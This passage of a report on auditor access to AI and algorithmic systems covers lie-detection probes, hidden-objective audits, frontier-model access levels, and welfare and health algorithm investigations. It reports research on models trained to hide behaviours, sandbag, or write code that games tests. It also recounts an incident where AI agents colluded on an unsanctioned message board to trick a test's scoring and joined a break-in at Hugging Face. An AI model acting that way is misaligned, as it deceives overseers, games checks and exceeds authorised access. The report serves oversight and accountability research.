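The experiment covers only one way of cheating. The dishonest developer passed on real internal activity from the wrong query, and the probe tested for the mismatch. If a company instead set up a separate, fairer model for the audit, that model's answers and internal activity would match. To detect that, the auditor would have to compare the audited model with the one customers use.

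Auditors don't need to see inside the model to guard against a company that changes its system's behaviour during an audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proposes that auditors bring their own set of cases with known correct answers. A platform that alters its decisions to look fair may get some of these cases wrong, which would reveal the manipulation. Auditors can also send test queries through ordinary customer accounts, so the company can't tell them from normal use. Independent researchers are well placed to do this, and Vadlamani and colleagues note that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

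### Detecting lies in language models

In their third task, Goyal and colleagues used recorded conversations with four open language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe had to classify whether the reply was a lie, using the question and the reply but not the instructions.

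The table shows the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same plus six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given access to one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, better than the 0.90 scored by a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit of hidden-layer access came from that one layer, the closest to the output of those tested. Under the definitions used here, this is grey-box access, so for this task a company could give an auditor most of what it needs without handing over the weights. Computing power mattered little, since making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035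 with 3,000 transcripts.

Full access added far more for Mistral's model than for Google's, because a small probe with 3,000 transcripts scored 0.78 for Mistral's and 0.91 for Google's from the text alone. A regulator that set the required level of access by testing one model could set it too low for another.

A high AUROC does not make a detector ready for use. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it will flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies, and someone will have to check all 1,080.

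The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In some of the new lies, a model denied knowing the answer to a question because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In others, a model gave a false description of its own character. On one task, models deliberately chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects, and the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models did no better than chance.

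More transcripts often made performance on new lies slightly worse, and more access did the same for some kinds of lie. A likely explanation is that the probes learned details of the original lies, perhaps including traces of the hidden instruction to deceive. An auditor or an internal team using the same tools would face this problem when looking for a kind of deception nobody has seen before.

### What the experiment leaves out

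Goyal and colleagues studied only three tasks, and two used small classifiers with five inputs and artificial data. The lie-detection task used real language models, but the lies came from a benchmark. A commercial hiring system that reads whole CVs could behave differently from the models in these tasks.

The study's highest level of access was also lower than what many internal teams have. The probes used hidden layers, but the experiment did not cover fine-tuning, gradients, training data or documents, so it does not test several of the techniques Casper and colleagues based their argument on.

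The results also depend on the probes. Another method might find more with the same access, so the scores are a minimum for what an auditor can achieve. Training the probes took hundreds or thousands of examples with known answers, which a real auditor might not have. The researchers also chose the queries in advance, while a human auditor can follow up a suspicious answer with a better question.

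### Searching for a hidden objective

Finding out whether a model has a hidden aim is harder than checking whether a particular reply is a lie when the auditor doesn't know what the aim might be. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues staged such a search in their 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue high scores from its training process instead of doing what its developers wanted, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then looked for it.

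*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams auditing the model succeeded. The team that failed could only query the model through an API, as Goyal and colleagues note, while the successful teams had the weights and the training data. This is direct evidence that deeper access helps people doing the same task, but it comes from only four teams and one model. The comparison also cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data.

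Sheshadri and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, ran a larger test with an AI investigator in place of human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers varied the investigator's tools and ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

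The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58 per cent with its best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different opening passages, which the target model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. This counts as black-box access because the investigator sees only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow it.

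Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, they reduced success by about 4 percentage points. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 points.

These results seem to contradict those of Marks and colleagues, but the human teams who succeeded in that study could consult training data, which the AI investigator never had. The investigator also made poor use of what it saw. One model secretly wrote code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. An internal tool correctly pointed towards programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A skilled internal team might get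 more from the same tool.

Query methods have also improved since the 2025 game. One black-box technique in AuditBench, which has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, comes from Marks and colleagues' study. The team that failed might have done better with a more flexible way to query the model.

Black-box access may be less useful for detecting sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose can look exactly like one that lacks the ability. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

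### Three access levels for frontier models

Evaluators of frontier models also need information and time, which these experiments did not vary. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) combine model access, information and time in three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. They wrote the paper partly because the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

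| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, versions with fewer safeguards, the model's written reasoning, safety filters on or off | Word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, responses of the safety filters | Full internal activity and gradients, custom fine-tuning methods, full access to the safety filters |
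| Information | Outline of the training data, system prompt, summary statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Settings and tool connections in the released product, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, safety datasets |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
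| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with a significant jump in ability | Models with a very large jump in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more access than a customer gets. The evaluator can turn the filters off, put a dangerous question to a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, and read its reasoning.

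Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies. It gives evaluators word probabilities, which can save a great deal of testing. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing a particular dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read that probability directly instead of asking the question thousands of times. AL3 was more experimental, and they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. AL3 also brings greater security risks.

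Too little time can cancel out the benefit of deeper access. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their view, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators given thousands of pages of internal reports for one week probably couldn't use most of them.

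Researchers disagree about whether one kind of access can replace another. Goyal and colleagues find that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. Charnock and colleagues say that different kinds of access do not appear to replace one another, although word probabilities might partly offset a short testing period. They give the example of a backdoor, which is very hard to find through queries even when the evaluator has the full training data. Both positions are reasonable for the cases they describe, because more queries make an average more precise but do not reveal a trigger that the auditor has no reason to try.

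The access levels are a proposal based on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody has tested whether evaluators with AL2 find more dangerous abilities than those with AL1. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may give evaluators undisclosed access, and that others may read the Code of Practice differently.

### How much access each task needs

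The table gives the lowest level of access that the evidence supports for each task. Its last row rests on expert judgement because no experiment has compared levels of access for that task.

| Task | Access | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a gap between groups | Black-box | Hundreds or thousands of representative queries per group |
| Finding large faults in a prediction model | Black-box, with numerical scores | Many queries, and a check on each reported fault |
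| Catching swapped answers | Scores for crude swaps; hidden layers for careful ones, with limited success | Cases with known answers, and queries the company can't recognise |
| Detecting a familiar kind of lie | Grey-box, with one hidden layer | Labelled examples from the same model |
| Detecting a new kind of lie | No level is reliable yet | Better methods |
| Finding a hidden objective | Flexible black-box access in some cases; weights and training data in the 2025 game | Skilled investigators |
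| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Versions with fewer safeguards, and fine-tuning for more capable models | At least 20 business days, and information about training and internal tests |

With enough queries, an outside researcher could measure unequal treatment by a hiring or credit tool about as well as an employee could, as long as the company did not alter the tool's answers. A right to thousands of queries that return scores would be more useful for this than a right to read the source code. Yet the laws described earlier cover documents and code in much more detail than queries. One exception is that the Commission can set minimum query speeds and volumes when it evaluates a general-purpose model.

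Outside auditors can't match an internal team on a frontier model with ordinary customer access. They also need versions with fewer safeguards and some view of the model's internal activity, and access to the weights may help with the hardest searches. But even employees with full access don't yet have a reliable way to detect unfamiliar lies or well-hidden aims, so equal access wouldn't give outsiders one.

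## What training data, outcome records and documents reveal

Even all of a model's weights may not show an auditor why it does harm, because some causes lie outside the model. Auditors therefore also need training data, records of what later happened to people, and documents about how the organisation built and used the system. The developer may have trained the model to predict the wrong thing. For example, a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients might train a model to predict their bills, because bills are easier to measure than illness. The training data may also leave out many of the people the system will be used to assess. And staff can misuse an accurate score, for instance by treating a prompt to check someone's paperwork as proof of fraud.

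### A health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, software of this kind then scored about 200 million people a year.

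The researchers got their data from a large academic hospital that used the algorithm. They did not contact the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could report. For 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, they had:

- the previous year's insurance claims, which the algorithm used as inputs;
- the risk scores it produced;
- the target its manufacturer had trained it to predict;
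- each patient's later costs, diagnoses and test results;
- each patient's race, as reported to the hospital.

The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. It asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured medical need equally well for both groups, the two groups should have been equally ill. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients' test results also showed higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

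The same comparison for costs showed almost no bias. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The algorithm, which the manufacturer had trained to predict costs, did so about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Earlier research suggested several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how much care Black patients needed.

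An auditor with less data could easily have cleared the algorithm. Race was not an input, so an auditor could not test for bias by submitting the same patient twice with only the race changed. An auditor with only the scores and the next year's bills would have found accurate predictions for both racial groups. The bias appeared only when the researchers linked the scores to both race and health.

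To estimate its size, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table shows which patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

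| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected, although it then found fewer of the most expensive patients. The better target depends on whether the programme exists mainly to save money or to treat the sickest people, and researchers can't determine that from the data.

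When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers suggested a target that combined health and costs, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records, so it doesn't show how many patients later received better care.

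The hospital's records also showed that doctors' review corrected little of the bias in the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each score band would have made it 26.9 per cent.

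### Welfare fraud systems in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Sweden

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, has examined several European systems that flag benefit recipients for investigation. It obtained very different material in each place, which makes it possible to compare what each kind of access revealed.

| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and code | Both | Both | Neither |
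| Training data | Individual records, without outcomes | Totals for each group | None |
| Outcomes of investigations | None by group | Totals for each group, calculated by the city | Individual records for 6,129 people |
| What journalists could establish | Which traits raised a person's score, and by how much | How errors changed between design and live use | Which groups the model wrongly flagged more often |
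| What they could not establish | Whether the model made more errors about some groups | Whether the city's totals were correct | Which inputs caused the differences |

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its 30,000 or so welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues (2023) ran the model on two copies of its training data, one with everyone listed as a man and the other with everyone listed as a woman. Nothing else differed, so any change in the scores came from the entry for gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch.

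This method can also separate the effect of one trait from those of related traits. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed only whether a person had one child or none, the factor for parents fell to 1.09, so most of the original difference came from those other traits, such as having been in a relationship.

The training data had faults that the model file would not have shown. Age had more influence on the score than any other variable, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Around half the people in the data had broken some rule, compared with 21 per cent of recipients whom the city investigated at random. The city had investigated some of them because of anonymous tips, and others because it had targeted a group, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.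 A model trained on such cases can learn patterns in whom the city used to suspect as well as in who broke the rules.

However, Braun and colleagues did not have the outcome for each person, so they could not tell whether women the model flagged were more often innocent than men it flagged. Their work did not stop the system either. Rotterdam had paused it in 2021 after criticism from government-backed auditors, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city said its own tests had also found bias.

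Amsterdam gave journalists better evidence about errors. The city was developing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and immediately agreed to a records request in January 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

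These totals showed how much the judgement of whether a model is fair can depend on the definition of fairness. For every 100 applicants without Dutch citizenship, the original model flagged about 53, of whom 18 did not warrant investigation. For every 100 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 35, of whom 14 did not. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, at 40 per cent compared with 33 per cent. The city decided to equalise the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged, because needless investigations harm people.

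The city then gave some training cases more weight and others less, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in tests. In a live pilot between June and August 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. Investigations mostly increased, although the city had wanted fewer. In November it announced that it was abandoning the pilot.

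The city had found the new bias itself, but the journalists could trace how it developed and look for effects the city had not tried to correct. They found, for example, that the reweighting had made the model less fair to full-time parents. Neither the journalists nor the city could compare the pilot with caseworkers' decisions over the same months, because the model had entirely replaced the ordinary screening. Earlier records had shown that caseworkers were biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men.

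Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused almost everything that Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked for, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. The journalists sent dozens of requests over three years and went to court twice. The agency argued that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection. As a test, the journalists asked for figures it had already printed in its annual reports, and it called those confidential too.

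They eventually obtained data from an inspectorate that supervises the agency. The inspectorate had criticised the model in 2018, and it released the dataset behind its report. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* explains that the data covered parents who had claimed compensation for staying home with a sick child in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them for investigation, and the agency had chosen another 1,047 at random.

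The randomly selected cases made the dataset especially useful because they showed how often each group made mistakes when the model had not chosen whom to check. Women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistakes, women were over 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with a foreign background 2.4 times as likely as others. The journalists could measure these errors without seeing the model, whereas in Rotterdam they had the model file and source code but could not measure them.

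The findings led to an official inquiry. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, wrote to the agency in June 2025, and its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the journalists' article. IMY's later decision records that the agency stopped using the model about a month before replying in September. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it stopped to check whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and had no plans to use it again because it now received absence data from employers. The inquiry may have influenced the agency's decision to stop, but the agency did not give it as a reason.

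### Freedom of information as a right of access

Freedom-of-information laws let people request records that public bodies already hold. Requesters usually don't need a university post or an approved project, unlike researchers who request platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act. This made the laws useful to journalists investigating welfare systems long before anyone proposed special access rights for AI.

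Requesting these records takes time and money. The team behind the Rotterdam investigation made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries and appealed against refusals in almost all of them, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). Some countries, including Ireland, also charge for requests. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to provide a model file and code, and it took nearly two years. Even then it refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists found the records, without names or postcodes, in the code behind the charts, where Rotterdam had included them by accident. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

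These laws generally apply only to public bodies, so a researcher can't use them to get a bank's credit model or a supermarket's hiring records. They can cover a company's work when a public body holds a copy, as Rotterdam did with the model Accenture helped it build. But an authority that rents a tool and receives only the scores may have no model to disclose, and it may also have promised the supplier confidentiality.

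Amnesty International asked NNIT, a company that worked on the Danish welfare authority's systems, about its contracts. NNIT cited confidentiality obligations and would not disclose whether it had checked the human rights risks before taking the work, according to Amnesty's article for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

### Checking that supplied data is complete

Outsiders who receive data still depend on the organisation that selected it. In 2021 researchers learned that a Facebook dataset they had used for about two years to study misinformation was incomplete. Facebook had provided it through Social Science One, a project set up to share its data with academics. The dataset covered views, clicks and shares of web links, but it omitted US users whose political leanings Facebook could not detect. They made up about half of its US users, according to The New York Times' *Facebook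 sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error when he saw that the dataset did not match a report Facebook had published on its most popular posts (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Facebook apologised and said it would correct the data, but some researchers had lost months of work. According to Engadget, Facebook told them that the data on users outside the United States was accurate.

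One research team could measure how much the error mattered because it had an independent source. *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) compares Facebook's original dataset with a sample from the audience-measurement company Nielsen. Fake news received 2.5 per cent of clicks on Facebook in the Nielsen sample and 10 per cent in Facebook's dataset. Some of the gap came from a restriction the researchers knew about. Facebook's dataset included only links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely to be shared. Applying a similar restriction to the Nielsen sample raised its figure to 7 per cent, which left 3 percentage points unexplained.

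After Facebook added the missing users, its figure also fell to 7 per cent. The remaining gap had come from missing data, although the team had wondered whether differences between phone and computer users explained it. The correction did not change their main conclusion that the dataset overstated the share of fake news. The error had also made Facebook look worse than it was, which counts against one researcher's suspicion that the company was deliberately undermining their work.

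Similar checks work for other systems. Braun and colleagues found the shortage of young people in Rotterdam's data by comparing the data with public statistics on welfare recipients. In Amsterdam, the journalists compared the city's totals with its internal reports. The two sets of figures largely matched, but the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some figures differed from its published report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but acknowledged that the method required trust.

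The simplest way to check whether records are complete is to count them. If a welfare office has reported 1,000 investigations in a year but supplies records of 870, a researcher should ask what happened to the other 130. If the office left out people who had won appeals, the model would appear more accurate than it was. Counting can't reveal a false entry, or an omission from both the data and the published total. To find these, a researcher needs a separate source, such as copies of decision letters from the people affected.

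### Missing data on race, disability and other traits

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. The developers of the US health algorithm had left race out of its inputs, but Obermeyer and colleagues could test for racial bias because the hospital recorded race separately. Without those records, the algorithm would have been just as biased, but the researchers could not have detected it.

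Rotterdam's data did not record ethnicity directly, so Braun and colleagues used language as a proxy. About 20 of the model's 315 variables concerned language. The proxy is imperfect because some immigrants speak good Dutch and, as the city pointed out, some people born in the Netherlands have poor literacy. Knowing what share of Rotterdam's welfare recipients had a migrant background would have helped the journalists judge how well the proxy worked, but the city refused to tell them.

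Even when the records include several traits, outsiders may be unable to combine them. The Swedish inspectorate supplied five versions of its dataset, each with a different trait, such as gender or foreign background, but gave no way to match people across them. The journalists could therefore study women and people with foreign backgrounds separately, but not women with foreign backgrounds. In Rotterdam, where each record had all the variables, they found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

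A British assessment covered disability, a trait that journalists could not compare using the Amsterdam and Swedish data. In February 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions examined a model that selects Universal Credit payments for fraud checks, and found statistically significant differences for every protected characteristic it analysed, including disability, age and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the assessment through a freedom-of-information request, according to Computer Weekly. "Statistically significant" means a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and does not show how large it is.

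Disability is hard to study even when an organisation records it. A single yes-or-no entry puts a blind applicant in the same group as one with depression, though a system may treat them very differently. Splitting the group by type of disability leaves few people in each category. If a model flagged 50 blind applicants and half of those flags were wrong, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, which could hide a considerable bias.

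### Interpreting records with documents and interviews

Files can mislead readers who don't know how staff used them. Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city's handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and officials confirmed to Braun and colleagues that nobody had used it. An auditor who read only the code might have concluded that the city ran the test routinely. Officials could not always explain the data, either: many people's language appeared as "0", and the city admitted that it didn't know what this value meant.

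Recorded outcomes can be just as hard to interpret. Amsterdam acknowledged that its staff had to use subjective judgement when labelling past applications as worthy of investigation. A prediction therefore counted as "correct" if it matched an investigator's judgement, even if that judgement was wrong.

In Sweden, the agency estimated fraud by checking a random sample of claims and counting any claim with two or more wrongly paid days as deliberate. Nobody had investigated whether those parents meant to cheat. Lighthouse Reports calculated that this rule classed nearly a quarter of claims with mistakes as fraud, and that a four-day minimum would have reduced the share to just over 6 per cent. The agency had used its fraud estimates to justify both the model and the secrecy around it.

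People subject to a system can also point auditors to questions that the data alone would not suggest. Before testing Rotterdam's model, the journalists interviewed more than a dozen people whom the city had investigated for fraud. They used these accounts to choose which combinations of traits to test, including those of a mother with money problems and a migrant in shared housing. The interviews also showed that a high score could lead to investigators searching through laundry and counting toothbrushes to work out who lived in a home.

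Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of frontier models receive governance records and interview staff in addition to examining the model. Outsiders who rely on freedom-of-information laws usually have no right to such interviews, so they depend on officials' willingness to explain the records. Rotterdam's officials answered many of the journalists' questions. The Swedish agency refused to tell Lighthouse Reports why two days of wrong payments counted as fraud, saying the answer would help people cheat.

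## What outside evaluators could do when they worked inside AI companies

A few companies have let outsiders work alongside their staff and ask for explanations as well as records. These arrangements, which all depended on the company's consent, are the closest existing tests of whether outsiders with an employee's access can do an internal team's work.

The table compares four that have produced findings. Academics carried out the first, and the evaluator METR carried out the other three.

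| | Facebook and Instagram election studies, from 2020 | Risk exercise at four AI companies, early 2026 | Investigation at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could see | Analysis code and results, but no raw user data | Models' written reasoning, and non-public information on their use and monitoring | About 1,300 records of agents' activity and reasoning; some staff | A private risk report, internal data and about 15 interviews |
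| What they could run | Experiments on volunteers, with Meta staff handling the data | Tests on each company's most capable internal model | Follow-up experiments, but no queries to the main model involved | Their own analysis of the company's data |
| What they could change | Volunteers' feeds, within limits Meta set | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| What they could publish | Their own conclusions, after privacy and legal checks | A joint report that no company could veto, minus redactions | A report, minus redactions | A report, minus redactions |
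| Time and computing power | Three years before the first papers | A one-month assessment window | Six days on site; AI use worth about $400,000 | Eleven weeks; free AI use |

### The 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta let 17 academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. Some volunteers deactivated their accounts, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. The first four papers came out in July 2023 and found that changing people's feeds had not reduced political polarisation.

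The academics controlled the design and the conclusions, and took no money from Meta, although the company paid for the research. They could not open the raw data. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a note from a research centre whose staff included one of the academics, explains that Meta employees ran the analyses on individual users' records. The academics checked the code and sometimes watched over a shared screen. Outside researchers can get raw data by becoming temporary employees of a platform, but this team chose not to because it thought being on Meta's payroll would damage its credibility.

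Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership for three years and sat in on 350 online meetings. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called it "independence by permission" and argued that other projects should not copy it. Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that Meta could refuse work on privacy or legal grounds and would not let the academics invent new features to test.

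The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who followed whom and understood that Meta had refused. After a journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a reluctance to volunteer information. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to offer more.

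Meta may also have influenced which results the public saw first. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show little effect and pushed to finish them early, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* These experiments were also the easiest to analyse, which was an innocent reason to put them first.

The people who ran the project describe it more favourably. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), a later paper from the project by the academics and their Meta co-authors, stresses the project's "unprecedented access" and extensive safeguards for research integrity. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as fully independent. These accounts don't really conflict with Wagner's, because the academics decided what their results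 meant but Meta had a large say in which questions they could ask.

### METR's exercise with four AI companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. Each also supplied information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly its models were improving.

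METR mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

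Researchers with only customer access could not have assessed how closely a company watches its own agents, because the public version of a model doesn't show this. METR's exercise covered parts of two tasks that internal teams normally do, testing models before release and monitoring their use.

The companies could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, but they could not veto the joint report. This gave METR more freedom than some earlier agreements, which required it to submit evaluations for approval. In return, METR let any company withdraw without public notice up to the point when that company approved its information for release. Four companies appear in the report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to withdraw, reports on these terms will make the industry look safer than it is.

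METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Internal auditors face similar pressure from their employers, and outside evaluators may still worry about whether a company will invite them back.

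### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study why the agents behaved as they did. Two came from METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, was working for METR under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

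OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the results, writes that the most common motive was to learn how the test's scoring system worked so they could trick it. The agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Hugging Face could have learned from its own logs that somebody had broken in, but probably not why. Investigators needed the reasoning records, which OpenAI held, to learn the motive.

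The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. Nearly all the data covered 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since disclosed two things the outside researchers could not examine: agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

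METR had wanted a broader investigation. Shortly after the break-in became public, it called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, or at least review the company's investigation, and to trace the agents' motives back to their training (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* point out that the agreement limited the researchers to seven questions, none of them about how the behaviour had arisen.

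The researchers also could not query the internal model behind roughly 95 per cent of the activity. They could read what it had done but could not rerun it under slightly different conditions to see what made it join the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The outsiders may therefore have had the same access to this model as most employees, but that was not enough to establish why it joined the attack.

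The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to look at more data and run further experiments, for a total of six days. Even if all three researchers were there throughout, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to cover them all. They therefore used AI to read most of the material, which cost OpenAI about $400,000 at list prices. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident, did much of this reading. One AI summary was misleading because it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, though the researchers saw no sign that the AI reader had done this on purpose. An internal team would also need AI to read records on this scale, but it would have more time to check the summaries.

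OpenAI could redact the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond the redactions marked in the text, and that METR had taken no payment. One LessWrong commenter still refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. That is a fair criticism of the arrangement, but it doesn't make the findings wrong. Several findings were embarrassing to OpenAI, and the researchers listed what they could not examine.

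### What private evidence changed at Anthropic

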